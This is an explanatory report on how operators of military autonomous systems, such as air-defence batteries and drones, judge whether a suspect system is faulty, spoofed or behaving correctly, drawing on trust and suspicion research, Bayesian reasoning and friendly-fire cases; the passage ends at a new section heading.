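# Operator Trust and the Use of Military Autonomous Systems Suspected of Malfunction

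## The systems, the people who run them, and what can go wrong

Military autonomous systems are weapons and supporting software that do part of the work of finding, choosing or striking a target without a person directing each step. They include shipboard missile systems that fire faster than a crew could react, and drones that steer themselves over the last stretch of an attack. All of them malfunction at times. A crew that notices something odd has to decide, often within seconds, whether to keep using a system before anyone knows if it is faulty. That decision depends partly on operator trust, which is the willingness to rely on a system when the outcome is uncertain.

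Only some of these systems are autonomous weapon systems in the strict sense. The US Department of Defense, in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines one as a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage (attack) targets without further action by its operator. An operator-supervised version lets a person step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, although it may find candidates, rank them, time the shot and home in on the target by itself. These definitions are American, and the Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs US lawmakers, notes that international forums have not agreed on one. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, calls this a critical gap now that the Pentagon is building AI into its weapons.

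### Three kinds of system

Air-defence systems with automatic modes come closest to the strict definition. The US Navy's Aegis combat system, in service since the 1980s, links a warship's radar to its missiles. The crew can decide when to fire, or they can set Aegis to fire on any track that meets criteria they entered beforehand, while someone watches and can stop it. Navies accept this because a salvo of missiles may leave no time for a person to approve each shot. The US Department of Defense requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but it exempts supervised systems that defend ships or bases against sudden attack and fire at objects rather than people. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, a legal commentary from July 2026, counts a smaller system among fielded autonomous weapons: the Marine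 Corps' newly chosen Bullfrog, which tracks drones and aims a gun at them automatically. Automatic aiming alone doesn't establish that a weapon meets the strict definition, because a person may still have to fire it.

Some drones can fly themselves to a target that a person has chosen. The Switchblade 600, made by the American firm AeroVironment, is a loitering munition, a small aircraft that circles until its operator finds a target and then dives into it. The operator marks the target on a touchscreen showing the camera picture and can call off the dive until shortly before impact. Self-guidance is attractive because most drones depend on a continuous radio link. When an enemy cuts that link, they fall out of the sky or drift off course, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. Automatic target recognition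 and navigation aids have become routine in Ukraine. CSIS says nobody has yet fielded a drone that does the whole job alone, though Russia's V2U comes closest.

Some military software recommends targets but does not fire weapons. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir built for the US military, merges feeds from many sensors for intelligence and targeting, and the Pentagon made it a formal programme in March 2026. Analysts disagree on whether such software counts as autonomous. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, holds that a system which identifies a target and leaves a person to decide is not autonomous as such. CSIS would extend the term to software that directs weapons, arguing that it will soon select and engage targets with no person in between. The Pentagon could address the question when it updates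 *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, the directive that contains its definitions. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, gave it 90 days to do so. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because much depends on whether the person who approves a target knows enough to refuse it. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) makes this a condition of any claim that a human is in control.

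### What each person can see and stop

In Ukraine, it takes three to six people to hit a target with one first-person-view drone, which a pilot flies using video from its onboard camera. CSIS lists a pilot, someone who watches sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides on the attack. The people who repair the drone and the company that made it are further removed from the attack, and nobody involved sees the whole operation.

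The operator, who runs or supervises the system, has the live picture, the map, the alerts and the stop control. Puscas, drawing on engineering research, says the operator must be able to observe the system's state, predict its behaviour and influence it. The usefulness of the stop control depends on the operator's attention, but people cannot watch a quiet screen indefinitely, and the more reliable the automation is, the less ready they tend to be when it fails. Scharre emphasises when the operator can intervene. A semi-autonomous system stops after each task and waits for approval. A supervised system continues until somebody intervenes, so damage can mount while the operator is still working out that something is wrong. A fully autonomous system gives the operator no chance to intervene until the task is over.

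The commander, who orders the system's use, usually knows less about the machine but more about the situation around it, from sources such as neighbouring units' reports or intelligence about enemy jammers. Commanders can forbid an attack, change the mode or pull the system off the mission, but they exercise much of their control earlier, when they set limits. In April 2026 the chair of the UN expert group on autonomous weapons called on states to ensure several such limits, which JURIST reproduces. They include a responsible chain of command, effects that people can anticipate, mission settings that the system cannot significantly alter, timely deactivation and a defined area of operation.

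A maintainer works on a drone before and after a mission, with access to its fault logs, self-test results and parts. This is enough to keep a suspect drone on the ground, but it doesn't help with one already in the air. The manufacturer knows the design and the code and, if the military shares its logs, can compare one drone with every other of its type. It can send out a warning or a corrected version, but it normally cannot see the engagement or stop it. The Department of Defense's directive sets duties for commanders and operators but none for maintainers or manufacturers, the two groups best placed to find a cause. Contracts and service regulations presumably have to fill that gap.

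### One drone, six explanations

In an invented case, a drone is flying east towards a target that its commander has approved, and the pilot's screen shows a bridge dead ahead. The bridge then slides towards the right-hand edge of the screen. The drone is now heading north of its route, but no warning has come on.

| Cause | What may have happened to this drone |
|---|---|
| Hardware fault | The compass has worked loose, so the drone turns while its instruments show it flying straight |
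| Software error | A mistake in the route program makes it skip a turning point |
| Use outside the tested conditions | Its camera navigation, tested over green fields, matches snow-covered ground to the wrong place on the map |
| Jamming or spoofing | A false satellite signal puts it south of its real position, and it corrects northwards |
| Tampering | Somebody altered the route file before take-off |
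| Correct behaviour that the operator did not expect | Headquarters added a no-fly zone an hour ago, and the drone is going round it |

For the first seconds, perhaps minutes, the pilot sees the same thing in every case. The camera shows where the nose is pointing but not why it is pointing there. The moving map plots the position that the drone has calculated for itself, so it is not an independent check. If a false signal throws off that calculation, the map is wrong too. Warning lights come on only for faults that the designers thought to test for.

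A malfunction is an unintended departure from what a system's makers designed or its owners approved. It may come from a loose part, a coding mistake or an untested condition. Manipulation includes jamming, which drowns out a signal, spoofing, which replaces a signal with a false one, and tampering with software, data or parts. An enemy, an insider or a supplier may be responsible. The detour around the no-fly zone is neither malfunction nor manipulation, because nothing is wrong with the drone. The Department of Defense calls nearly all of this "failure", which it defines to include any "actual or perceived" loss of intended function, from human error and coding errors to jamming and infiltration of the supply chain. That broad definition suits a policy meant to prevent unintended attacks, but it is less useful to a crew, because a perceived failure and an actual one may call for opposite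 responses.

Any large system is almost certain to contain some software errors. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines of code, which rigorous testing has in some cases cut to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has over 20 million lines of code, so even the lowest of those rates would leave about 2,000 errors, most of them presumably harmless. Testers also cannot try every condition. When eight F-22 fighters crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific, all their onboard computers shut down and the aircraft were nearly lost. Scharre treats this as an unforeseen interaction with the environment, but one could also call it a coding error that only the date line exposed. The causes of malfunction can overlap in other ways too. For example, a spoofed signal could trigger a bug that had had no effect for years.

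Image-recognition software can also report high confidence when it is wrong. In a 2015 experiment that Scharre describes, neural networks (programs that learn from examples rather than follow written rules) labelled patterns that look like static to people as animals or everyday objects, with more than 99.6% confidence. A high confidence figure on the operator's screen is therefore weak evidence that the system is working. There are also civilian precedents for tampering. In the same year, two hackers showed they could take over the steering, brakes and transmission of certain cars on the road.

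Surprises from a system that is working properly are harder to design away, because buyers want the system partly for its ability to act in ways nobody specified in advance. In Scharre's example, engineers build a self-driving car because nobody can say in advance when it will have to stop or turn. Such surprises can be dangerous, as they were for the pilots of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. The airspeed sensors froze and the autopilot disengaged, but the aircraft was still flying normally at a proper speed and height. The crew misread its behaviour and stalled it, and it crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. Scharre puts part of the blame on poor displays and on automation whose workings the pilots could not see.

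### Trust and the words around it

The first explanation the drone's pilot thinks of will depend on what she already believes about the drone. She may feel suspicion, a state of doubt in which an operator suspends judgement, looks for more information and considers that someone may intend harm. Suspicion differs from low trust. A pilot who has flown the same drone with a bad compass for a month may trust it very little without being suspicious, because she knows what is wrong with it.

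The psychologist Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways people act on trust. Compliance is acting on a system's alert or recommendation. Reliance is leaving the system unchecked while it gives no alert. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, by Wickens and Colcombe, shows why the distinction is needed. Student pilots steered a cursor with a joystick while an alert warned them of aircraft on a collision course. In two experiments, the simple on-off form of the alert judged 60 of every 80 aircraft correctly, but its mistakes differed. In the first, it gave 10 false alarms and missed 10 conflicts. For the second, the researchers set it to sound more readily, and it gave 16 false alarms and missed 4 conflicts.

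Overall accuracy stayed at 75%, but the alert was now right less often when it sounded (72% of the time, down from 78%) and more often when it stayed silent (82%, up from 71%). A sensible pilot would comply with the alert slightly less and rely on its silence more. The students did comply less, and they also did better at the steering task, as one would expect if they felt free to leave the traffic display alone. Because they were trainees using a cockpit display and were not under fire, the distinction between compliance and reliance is more likely to apply to weapons than the specific numbers are.

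Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the system is in the current conditions. Puscas takes the idea from the researchers Lee and See, and calls trust that is too high over-trust and trust that is too low under-trust. For example, a hypothetical drone that navigated correctly on 95 of 100 flights over a test range without jamming should be trusted much less near an enemy jammer.

Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without adequate checking, is one form of over-trust. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, a cruiser equipped with Aegis, mistook Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner with 290 people aboard, for a fighter and shot it down. Puscas blames an overcomplicated display, which gave the controllers the false impression that the airliner was descending towards the ship, and the controllers' confidence in Aegis, which was so high that they failed to challenge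 its identification. Of these two errors, only the failure to challenge the identification is automation bias.

Compliance in this sense means following the system's recommendation, although soldiers also use the word for following orders or the law. Suppose that targeting software marks a warehouse as a missile store and recommends striking it, but the commander orders the operator to hit the workshop next door instead. Live video then shows medics carrying patients into both buildings, and no sign of weapons in either. The operator would comply with the software by striking the warehouse and obey the commander by striking the workshop. Lawful use would mean striking neither, because the operator has a legal duty to call off an attack when the target proves to be civilian.

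### Using a faulty system, abandoning a sound one

The pilot whose drone has swung north can err by continuing to use it when it is faulty or under enemy influence, or by giving it up when it is working.

Continuing to use a suspect system can kill civilians or friendly forces, as when American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down allied aircraft over Iraq in 2003. When tensions between states are high, it can also start fighting that nobody wanted. In Scharre's analysis, the damage depends on the weapon's payload, location, rate of fire and range, and on how long it runs before somebody corrects it. The same bug could do far more damage in a bomber carrying 40,000 pounds of ordnance than in a small drone armed with a pistol.

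Giving up a sound system leaves fewer traces, but it also does harm. Russia sent about 5,300 attack drones and 222 missiles against Ukrainian cities in October 2025, by CSIS's figures, and an air defence battery can't stop any of them if its crew has wrongly switched it off. Drones also fly roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides of that war, so a unit that grounds its drones gives up most of its striking power or sends people in their place. Rescuing those people can take a large force. When an American F-15E went down over Iran in April 2026, the rescue of its two crew members took 155 aircraft. The Department of Defense acknowledges the harm of holding back when it explains that minimising failure does not mean never engaging a target.

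Whether a crew should keep using a suspect system depends on how likely it is to be faulty and how much harm each possible error would do. Let *p* be the chance that the system is faulty, *F* the harm from using it if it is, and *A* the harm from abandoning it if it is sound. Carrying on has the lower expected harm when *pF* is less than (1 − *p*)*A*, or equivalently when *p* is less than *A*/(*A* + *F*). With invented values of 9 for *F* and 1 for *A*, the crew should stop once the chance of a fault passes 10%. If missiles are on their way and *A* rises to 9, the threshold moves to 50%. No crew can measure lives, ships and ground so neatly on one scale, and the law forbids some attacks whatever the result. Still, the same odd behaviour can justify switching off a target-recommending program when there is no immediate threat and leaving an air-defence battery running during an attack.

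Trusting a faulty system and grounding a sound one both do more harm when many units share a design. A software flaw in one drone is likely to be in every identical drone, as Scharre points out, so a single swerve over a bridge may be the first sign of a flaw in several hundred aircraft. But the swerve may also come from a loose compass in that one drone, in which case grounding them all would take several hundred sound drones out of the fight.

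## Telling a fault from enemy interference or a false alarm

The pilot whose drone has swung north has six possible explanations to consider while it is still flying. She can rule out some from her seat, but checking others requires help from a neighbouring crew or a maintainer, or the drone's records. It therefore makes sense to do the checks in order from quickest to slowest.

### Five checks

The pilot starts by comparing the drone's calculated position with an independent source, such as a ground radar track or a river junction she recognises in the camera picture. She can't use the moving map as that source because it shows the calculated position. If radar and map both put the drone north of its route, the calculated position is right, which makes spoofing or a camera-navigation error unlikely. The drone may still have skipped a turning point, followed an altered route file or detoured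 round a no-fly zone. If radar and map disagree, the navigation is probably wrong, but the cause could be either a false satellite signal or a camera system that matches snow-covered ground to the wrong field.

When two sources disagree, the operator also can't tell from the disagreement alone which one is wrong. The Torch's *Navigation system failure, severe weather, spatial disorientation lead to F-16C crash*, from the US Air Force's training command, describes a pilot whose standby indicator was giving errors and contradicted a wingman's cues. The mismatch deepened the pilot's disorientation. The pilot ejected at 1,730 feet, and the jet fell into the Yellow Sea. Even with a reliable third instrument, an operator may find only the symptom. Kim, Horowitz and colleagues (2018), in *Human-Machine Team (HMT) Concepts for Resilient Autonomous Systems*, point out that a cyberattack can damage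 one component directly or spread through connected subsystems, so the part that misbehaves may not be the part the enemy attacked.

Next she tests the control link by sending a harmless command, such as tilting the camera, and watching whether the picture moves. The picture is better evidence than an acknowledgement on her screen, because a compromised computer can acknowledge a command without carrying it out. A weak link and a burst of noise on the unit's electronic-warfare receiver suggest jamming. Without the noise, the cause may be a hill in the way or a damaged antenna. A healthy link doesn't rule out tampering, a software error or spoofing of satellite navigation, which arrives on a separate signal. Designers commonly program drones to circle or fly home when they lose contact, so a drone that turns back may be responding correctly to jamming.

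Comparing a drone with others helps its operator tell whether a problem is confined to that drone or shared. If drones from several manufacturers drift in the same valley at the same time, interference is the best guess, because they are unlikely all to have faulty compasses. If only the operator's model drifts, including some aircraft a hundred kilometres away, a flaw in their common software is more likely. If only the operator's drone is affected, the remaining explanations are a broken part, tampering with that aircraft, or a spoofer aimed at it alone. These patterns can mislead, because a software update that reaches every drone at midnight could cause a sudden, widespread failure that looks like an attack, and snow can confuse every drone that navigates by camera.

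By calling headquarters and the maintainers, the pilot should be able to find out what has changed since the drone last flew normally. The pilot would learn of the new no-fly zone this way, and the call may settle the question within a minute. Maintainers can also compare the software and route file with approved copies, using a digital fingerprint that changes if anybody alters a single character. If the fingerprints match and the maintainers computed them on a machine they trust, a swapped file is very unlikely, though the approved version could still contain a mistake. A recent change doesn't prove the cause, since units update software often and some faults will follow an update by coincidence. A clean maintenance record doesn't rule out tampering either, because an insider or supplier who tampered with the drone would be unlikely to record it.

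The logs can resolve much of what the other checks leave uncertain, but only if somebody saves them. Restarting the drone, the obvious remedy for odd behaviour, can overwrite the data needed to explain it. The crew should therefore copy the records of both the drone and its ground station before anyone restarts, updates or repairs it, and keep any parts that come off. Accident boards routinely preserve evidence. The one that examined the F-16C did so for possible lawsuits and disciplinary action, according to The Torch. If a drone accepted a false position, it will have recorded that position as true, so even an intact log may look normal until somebody compares it with a radar track. An intruder who can change the software may be able to change the log too. If the drone comes down in enemy territory, its owner has only the data it transmitted beforehand.

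### Suspicion as a state of mind

Checking takes effort, and suspicion gives an operator a reason to begin. *The Construct of State-Level Suspicion* (Bobko, Barelka and Hirshfield, 2014), which draws on fields from marketing to neurology, defines suspicion as simultaneous uncertainty, extra mental work (such as thinking up other explanations for a discrepancy) and a perception that somebody may mean harm. The paper calls this "state" suspicion because it comes and goes, unlike a person's general tendency to be suspicious.

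If any of these components is missing, the pilot is not suspicious in this sense. If she is wondering whether to blame the compass or the route program, she is uncertain and thinking hard, but she isn't suspicious until she considers that an enemy might be responsible. If she is sure that the enemy has spoofed her drone, she is no longer suspicious, because she has made up her mind and may stop checking.

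The definition includes malice, even though a fault is often the likelier cause, because malice affects how far the pilot can trust the evidence. An enemy who controls the drone's computer can adapt to her checks and feed her reassuring readings, which a loose compass cannot do.

From a review of existing research, Bobko and colleagues also propose that trust inhibits suspicion and that distrust can trigger it, a proposition they offered for others to test. If they are right, the crew with the longest run of good missions may be the slowest to start looking for a problem.

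An operator's suspicion can also be influenced by other people's. *Suspicion, Trust, and Automation* (Calhoun, Bobko and colleagues, 2017) summarises a US Air Force research programme that developed a 20-item questionnaire for measuring suspicion. In one of its experiments, people watched videos of students explaining their test scores, without knowing which students had cheated. The viewers became more suspicious after discussing the videos in a group, particularly when the researchers had planted someone who voiced suspicion, and the effects were large. Judging students is very different from flying drones, but the same might happen among crews who share a radio channel. The pilot would probably get less biased evidence by asking her neighbours where their maps put them than by asking whether they are being spoofed too.

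### When the attack detector is wrong

In *Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios*, Gay, Horowitz and colleagues (2019) tested the theory on 32 US Air Force officers. The officers ran simulated missions with an unmanned ground vehicle and an automated attack detector called a sentinel. The eight scenarios included attacks that the sentinel detected, attacks that it missed and false alarms. The researchers scored each officer and the sentinel as a team, based on how desirable the officer's decision was and how long it took. Their practical concern was that armed forces normally train operators to trust their systems rather than suspect them.

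The officers handled false alarms well, with 95.3% of their responses rated highly desirable, but had much more trouble with missed attacks. The researchers rated 17.2% of responses to missed attacks as less desirable and counted 21.9% as over-reliance. These percentages match 61, 11 and 14 responses out of 64, which is the total 32 officers would give over two scenarios of each kind. If the less desirable and over-reliant responses don't overlap, about 39% of responses to missed attacks fell short, compared with about 5% for false alarms. The officers still noticed something during missed attacks, since they grew more suspicious, looked for more information and took longer to respond.

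Alerts raised suspicion only when they accompanied a real attack. Gay's *Operator Suspicion and Detection/Response to Cyber-Attacks on Unmanned Systems*, a 2017 dissertation from the same line of work, suggests that an alert prompts the operator to search more widely, and that suspicion may form if the search turns something up. That would explain the good results with false alarms, where the officers presumably looked, found nothing wrong and carried on. In a missed attack, no alert prompts the search, so the officer has to notice the symptoms unaided and act on them even though the detector has reported nothing.

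Across the experiment, higher suspicion was correlated with worse team performance, but this doesn't establish that suspicion is harmful. A confusing scenario could cause both suspicion and mistakes, and careful checking takes time, which was part of the score. The findings on speed appear to conflict. Gay reports a negative correlation between suspicion and response time, which taken literally means that more suspicious officers answered faster, whereas Gay and colleagues found slower responses in the missed attacks. Both could be true if suspicion sped up responses in the other scenarios, or Gay's dissertation may have scored time so that a higher number meant a faster answer.

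The sample was small, at 32 officers. If the 64 responses were independent, the 21.9% would be compatible with a true rate from about 13% to 33%, and the real uncertainty is probably wider because the same officers answered more than once. Nobody was under fire, and an operator can stop a ground vehicle but not a fixed-wing drone. Attacks were also common. If the researchers balanced the remaining four scenarios in the same way, half the missions contained an attack, which gave officers good reason to keep looking for one.

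Later work moved from ground vehicles to drones. SERC's *Human-Machine Team (HMT) Concepts for Resilient Autonomous Systems* (2020), from a university research network that works for the Pentagon, describes a simulation in which pilots recruited at the Air Force Institute of Technology flew surveillance missions while cyberattacks degraded the drone. The pilots chose what to check and which recovery option to use, weighing the quality of each fix against the mission time it took. Afterwards they recorded their reasoning and confidence. The researchers expected a pilot with a sentinel to choose better than either alone, but warned that a simulation too unlike a real ground control station could invalidate the findings.

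*Trust and Suspicion as a Function of Cyber Security* (Alshammari, 2019) combined an experiment with interviews and concluded that air force operators need training in detecting and responding to attacks. The officers' results suggest that this training should include attacks during which the detector gives no alert. SERC similarly argues for simulators, where pilots can practise staying suspicious when there is no alert, without risking a real mission.

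### How much an alert is worth

How much an operator should trust an alert depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose, using invented figures, that the enemy attacks 1 mission in 200, and that the detector catches 90% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 5% of missions that are not attacked. Over 20,000 missions, the results would be as follows.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
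| Attack | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No attack | 995 | 18,905 | 19,900 |
| Total | 1,085 | 18,915 | 20,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,085 alerts come from attacks, so an alert means about an 8% chance of one. The detector works well, but attacks are so rare that a 5% error rate on missions without one produces eleven false alerts for every real one. A crew that gets this many false alerts may also start ignoring alerts altogether.

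The pilot now finds that the ground radar puts her drone far from where the map does. Suppose that such a mismatch is 20 times likelier on a mission with an attack than on one without. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies the odds:

(1 ÷ 199) × (0.90 ÷ 0.05) × 20 ≈ 1.81

The first term is the odds of an attack before any evidence, the second is the strength of the alert, and the third is the strength of the mismatch. Odds of 1.81 to 1 equal a probability of about 64%. The invented harm values used earlier put the threshold for stopping at 10%, or 50% when missiles are on their way. If an attack is the only thing that could be wrong, the alert alone gives a probability just under 10%, while the alert and the mismatch together give a probability above both thresholds.

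The multiplication is valid only if the two signs are independent, meaning that a false alert does not make a mismatch more likely. If the detector works by comparing the map with the same radar, the mismatch adds no new evidence, and the chance stays at 8%. The factor of 20 also compares attacks with all other missions, on most of which nothing is wrong. A broken navigation computer may produce the mismatch as often as an attack, so the same evidence points much less strongly to an enemy if the drone has a history of navigation failures.

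The same calculation works when the detector gives no alert. Without an alert, the chance of an attack falls to about 1 in 1,900, and a mismatch raises it only to about 1%. By these numbers, an operator who sees a mismatch but gets no alert will usually be right to conclude that the enemy is not involved. Close to an enemy jamming unit, where perhaps 1 mission in 5 comes under attack, the chance of an attack is about 34% after the same mismatch without an alert, and 82% after an alert alone. Intelligence about where the enemy operates can therefore matter more to the diagnosis than a better detector, and it usually comes from the commander rather than the drone.

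### When the first explanation is wrong

Investigators face the same uncertainty after the event. They have more time than the crew did, but they also have to deal with governments and commentators who may prefer a particular answer.

On the morning of March 2, 2026, the third day of the American war with Iran, missiles brought down three US F-15E fighters over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected safely. U.S. Central Command, the headquarters for American forces in the Middle East, said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot down the jets by mistake during Iranian air, missile and drone attacks. That phrase can refer to either a missile battery or a fighter. New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) treated the incident as a warning about automated weapons.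 It mentioned a *Wall Street Journal* report that blamed a Kuwaiti fighter, but said the consensus pointed to a Patriot battery and asked why the Patriot's software had failed to recognise American jets. Suspecting a Patriot was natural because Patriots had shot down allied aircraft in 2003.

When that article appeared on March 5, the evidence already pointed to a pilot. As of March 3, ground fire was no longer the leading theory, according to sources in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. A former fighter pilot told the magazine that the survival of all six crew members suggested shots from behind with small, heat-seeking missiles, and footage appeared to show one jet falling without its two tail fins. Newdick (2026), in *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day*, described another video, unconfirmed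 but apparently genuine, of a Kuwaiti F/A-18 flying close to a damaged F-15E. The Aviationist's *F-15E Pilot Downed Over Iran Had Also Survived Kuwaiti Friendly Fire Shootdown* (2026) cites an unnamed US official who told the *Journal* that one F/A-18 pilot had launched three missiles.

Why the pilot fired is still unknown. Allied pilots are supposed to query an aircraft's transponder, which broadcasts a code identifying it as friendly, and to look at the aircraft if no code comes back. Kuwaiti forces were tense because an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in the country the day before and more drones had just entered its airspace. A former F/A-18 pilot told Newdick that a ground controller might have directed the Kuwaiti pilot to the wrong aircraft, but found even that barely plausible. He could imagine one accidental launch, but not two, let alone three.

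Blaming a pilot doesn't rule out an equipment fault. New Lines Magazine asked whether all three transponders had failed or whether the fault was at the receiving end. Three separate failures at once would be a remarkable coincidence, so a shared cause is more likely, such as a wrong code loaded into all three jets, a faulty receiver in the F/A-18 or a pilot who never made the query. Only the last would be purely human error.

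Neither government appears to have published a final finding. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on October 5, lists the jets as destroyed by friendly fire and gives no cause. Toropin's *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (2026), an Associated Press story from December 6, still attributed the loss to Kuwaiti air defenses. The story was about an American F-16 lost two days earlier to what Central Command called "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft. The Pentagon announced the same day that this phrase would replace "friendly fire". The new phrase suggests an error in choosing the target but does not specify whether a person, a sensor or a program made it. Slayton's *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (2026) reports that the full investigation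 of the F-16 loss is continuing.

Accidents and enemy action are also easy to confuse when no automation is involved. After an American tanker aircraft crashed in Iraq in March 2026, killing its crew of six, early intelligence reports suggested the pilots had been dodging militia fire. Central Command disputed this. The American Legion (2026), a veterans' organisation, cited reporting in *The Atlantic* that investigators would probably call the crash an avoidable mishap in crowded airspace.

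The argument over the RQ-170 Sentinel has lasted far longer. In December 2011 Iran displayed one of these secret American reconnaissance drones, almost intact, and said that its electronic-warfare specialists had brought it down. American officials said that the drone had malfunctioned. An Iranian engineer told the *Christian Science Monitor* that Iran had jammed the control link, which left the drone on autopilot, and had then fed it false satellite positions so that it landed in Iran as if at its base in Afghanistan. Sceptics replied that military satellite signals are encrypted and that such an aircraft should also carry inertial navigation, which needs no outside signal. Each government had a motive for its account, since Iran gained prestige from a successful attack and the United States would rather admit to a fault than to a weakness that others could exploit. An enemy's self-serving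 account can still be right. Toropin notes that Iranian officials had blamed another US aircraft for the F-16's loss before Central Command did. Both accounts of the RQ-170's loss may be partly true, because jamming could have cut the link and a fault in the drone's response could then have caused its loss. Iran kept the aircraft and the records in it, which are the evidence most likely to settle the matter.

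In October 2007, a computerised anti-aircraft cannon fired out of control during an exercise at Lohatla, South Africa, killing nine soldiers. Early press reports raised the possibility of a software fault, and the accident became a common example of a robot weapon going out of control. South Africa had the gun, the wreckage and witnesses to examine, and its military blamed a mechanical failure. Even if that is correct, the design is still in question, because a gun that can swing towards its own side and keep firing after one part breaks lacks an effective safeguard, whether or not its computer was working.

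## How failures change operators' confidence

After an unexplained failure, a crew usually has to keep working with the same machine or others like it. When the pilot whose drone turned north flies again, her memory of the turn will affect how quickly she responds to the drone's next alert and how often she checks it when there is no alert. Psychologists have studied this kind of learning for decades, mostly with students using simple simulators and more recently with military pilots, cadets and soldiers.

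### False alarms and missed events

Suppose a drone has a warning for an overheating engine. After several false alarms, its operator learns that the warning is often wrong, so she responds more slowly and may eventually stop responding. After several misses, she learns that the engine may be overheating even when there is no warning, so she keeps checking the temperature gauge herself and has less attention for finding targets. If Meyer's two kinds of behaviour are independent, false alarms should reduce only compliance and misses only reliance.

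Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this on 32 students at the University of Illinois. The students used a joystick to control a drifting ball on a screen while watching a gauge below it. The gauge was deliberately hard to read. A student might have to work out that it showed about 5,975 and decide whether that was within 800 of 5,500. Each student completed 80 scored 30-second trials, and the gauge went out of range in half of them.

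One group of students had no aid. Each of the other three had an automated aid that played a synthetic voice whenever it classified the gauge as out of range. One aid was always right. Over 80 trials, another gave 32 false alarms but missed no failures, and the third missed 32 failures but gave no false alarms, so both were wrong 40% of the time. The researchers told the students which kind of mistake to expect. The table gives the share of trials on which students agreed with the aid, with the number of such trials per student in brackets.

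| Aid | Correct alert | Correct silence | False alarm | Missed failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 96% (40) | 93% (40) | none | none |
| Prone to false alarms | 93% (40) | 92% (8) | 35% (32) | none |
| Prone to misses | 100% (8) | 82% (40) | none | 5% (32) |

In the last two columns, agreeing with the aid means making a mistake. Students accepted about a third of the false alarms but overlooked only a twentieth of the failures that the aid missed, so those with the miss-prone aid must have watched the gauge closely. When each rate is weighted by its number of trials, students were right about 95% of the time with the perfect aid, 89% with the miss-prone aid and 82% with the false-alarm-prone aid. Students with no aid were also better at telling failures from normal readings than those with the false-alarm-prone aid, even though that aid flagged every real failure.

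False alarms also slowed the students down. They took 1.69 seconds to respond to a correct alert from the aid prone to false alarms, compared with 0.37 seconds for the miss-prone aid and 0.41 seconds for the perfect one. The delay suggests they checked the gauge before agreeing with the alert.

The joystick results contradicted the idea that compliance and reliance are independent. The aid prone to false alarms never missed a failure, so students could safely have ignored the gauge until they heard the voice, but they evidently kept checking it. Before any alert or failure, their average tracking error was 243, compared with 182 for students with the miss-prone aid and no more than 131 for either of the other groups. The difference between the two unreliable aids could have been due to chance, but the false alarms clearly reduced reliance as well as compliance.

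Dixon and colleagues offer three possible explanations. The false-alarm group heard 72 alerts in 80 trials and the miss group only 8, so the interruptions alone may have disrupted the false-alarm group's tracking. False alarms may also convince people that the whole aid is bad, because they are immediately obvious while a miss can pass unnoticed. Or the students may have been glancing at the gauge in advance so that they could judge the next alert faster.

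In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) used eye-tracking to study student pilots' attention. The 39 pilots flew a simulated drone, searched for camouflaged targets and watched the gauges for ten system failures. One aid missed three of the failures and gave one false alarm, while another gave three false alarms and missed one failure. When an alert sounded while they were inspecting a target, pilots with the miss-prone aid looked at the gauges after 4 seconds. Pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid took 16 seconds, almost as long as the 19 seconds that pilots with no aid took to look after a failure. In quiet periods, however, pilots relied less on the miss-prone aid. They spent 18.6% of their viewing time on the gauges with that aid, compared with 11.3% with the false-alarm-prone aid and 5.7% with a perfect one.

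The extra watching did not help much. During busy periods, pilots caught 58% of failures with the miss-prone aid and 42% with the false-alarm-prone one, compared with 92% with no aid. Each group had only about ten pilots, with ten failures per pilot, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors in a simulated drone collision*, tested the idea that false alarms do more damage because people notice them more. They made false alarms and misses equally noticeable in a drone collision-avoidance task with 68 participants. Trust fell by a similar amount with either kind of error, but participants complied more with the miss-prone aid and relied more on the one prone to false alarms, as Meyer's distinction predicts. The agreement rates in the table show the same pattern, since students accepted correct silence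 92% of the time from the aid prone to false alarms and 82% from the miss-prone one. The joystick results seem to conflict with this, but someone can keep glancing at a gauge without often overruling the aid's silence.

A crew would probably switch off a real alert that was wrong 40% of the time. Wickens and colleagues estimated that such aids stop being useful below about 70% reliability, and the aids in both Illinois experiments were less reliable than that. Failures are also far rarer in the field than in the laboratory, where they occurred in half the trials, so false alarms matter more in the field. Designers generally set alerts to sound readily because missing a failure usually does more harm than checking a false alarm. In the invented attack-detector example, false alerts outnumbered misses by about a hundred to one, so crews would learn about the detector's errors almost entirely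 from false alarms.

### One bad machine among several

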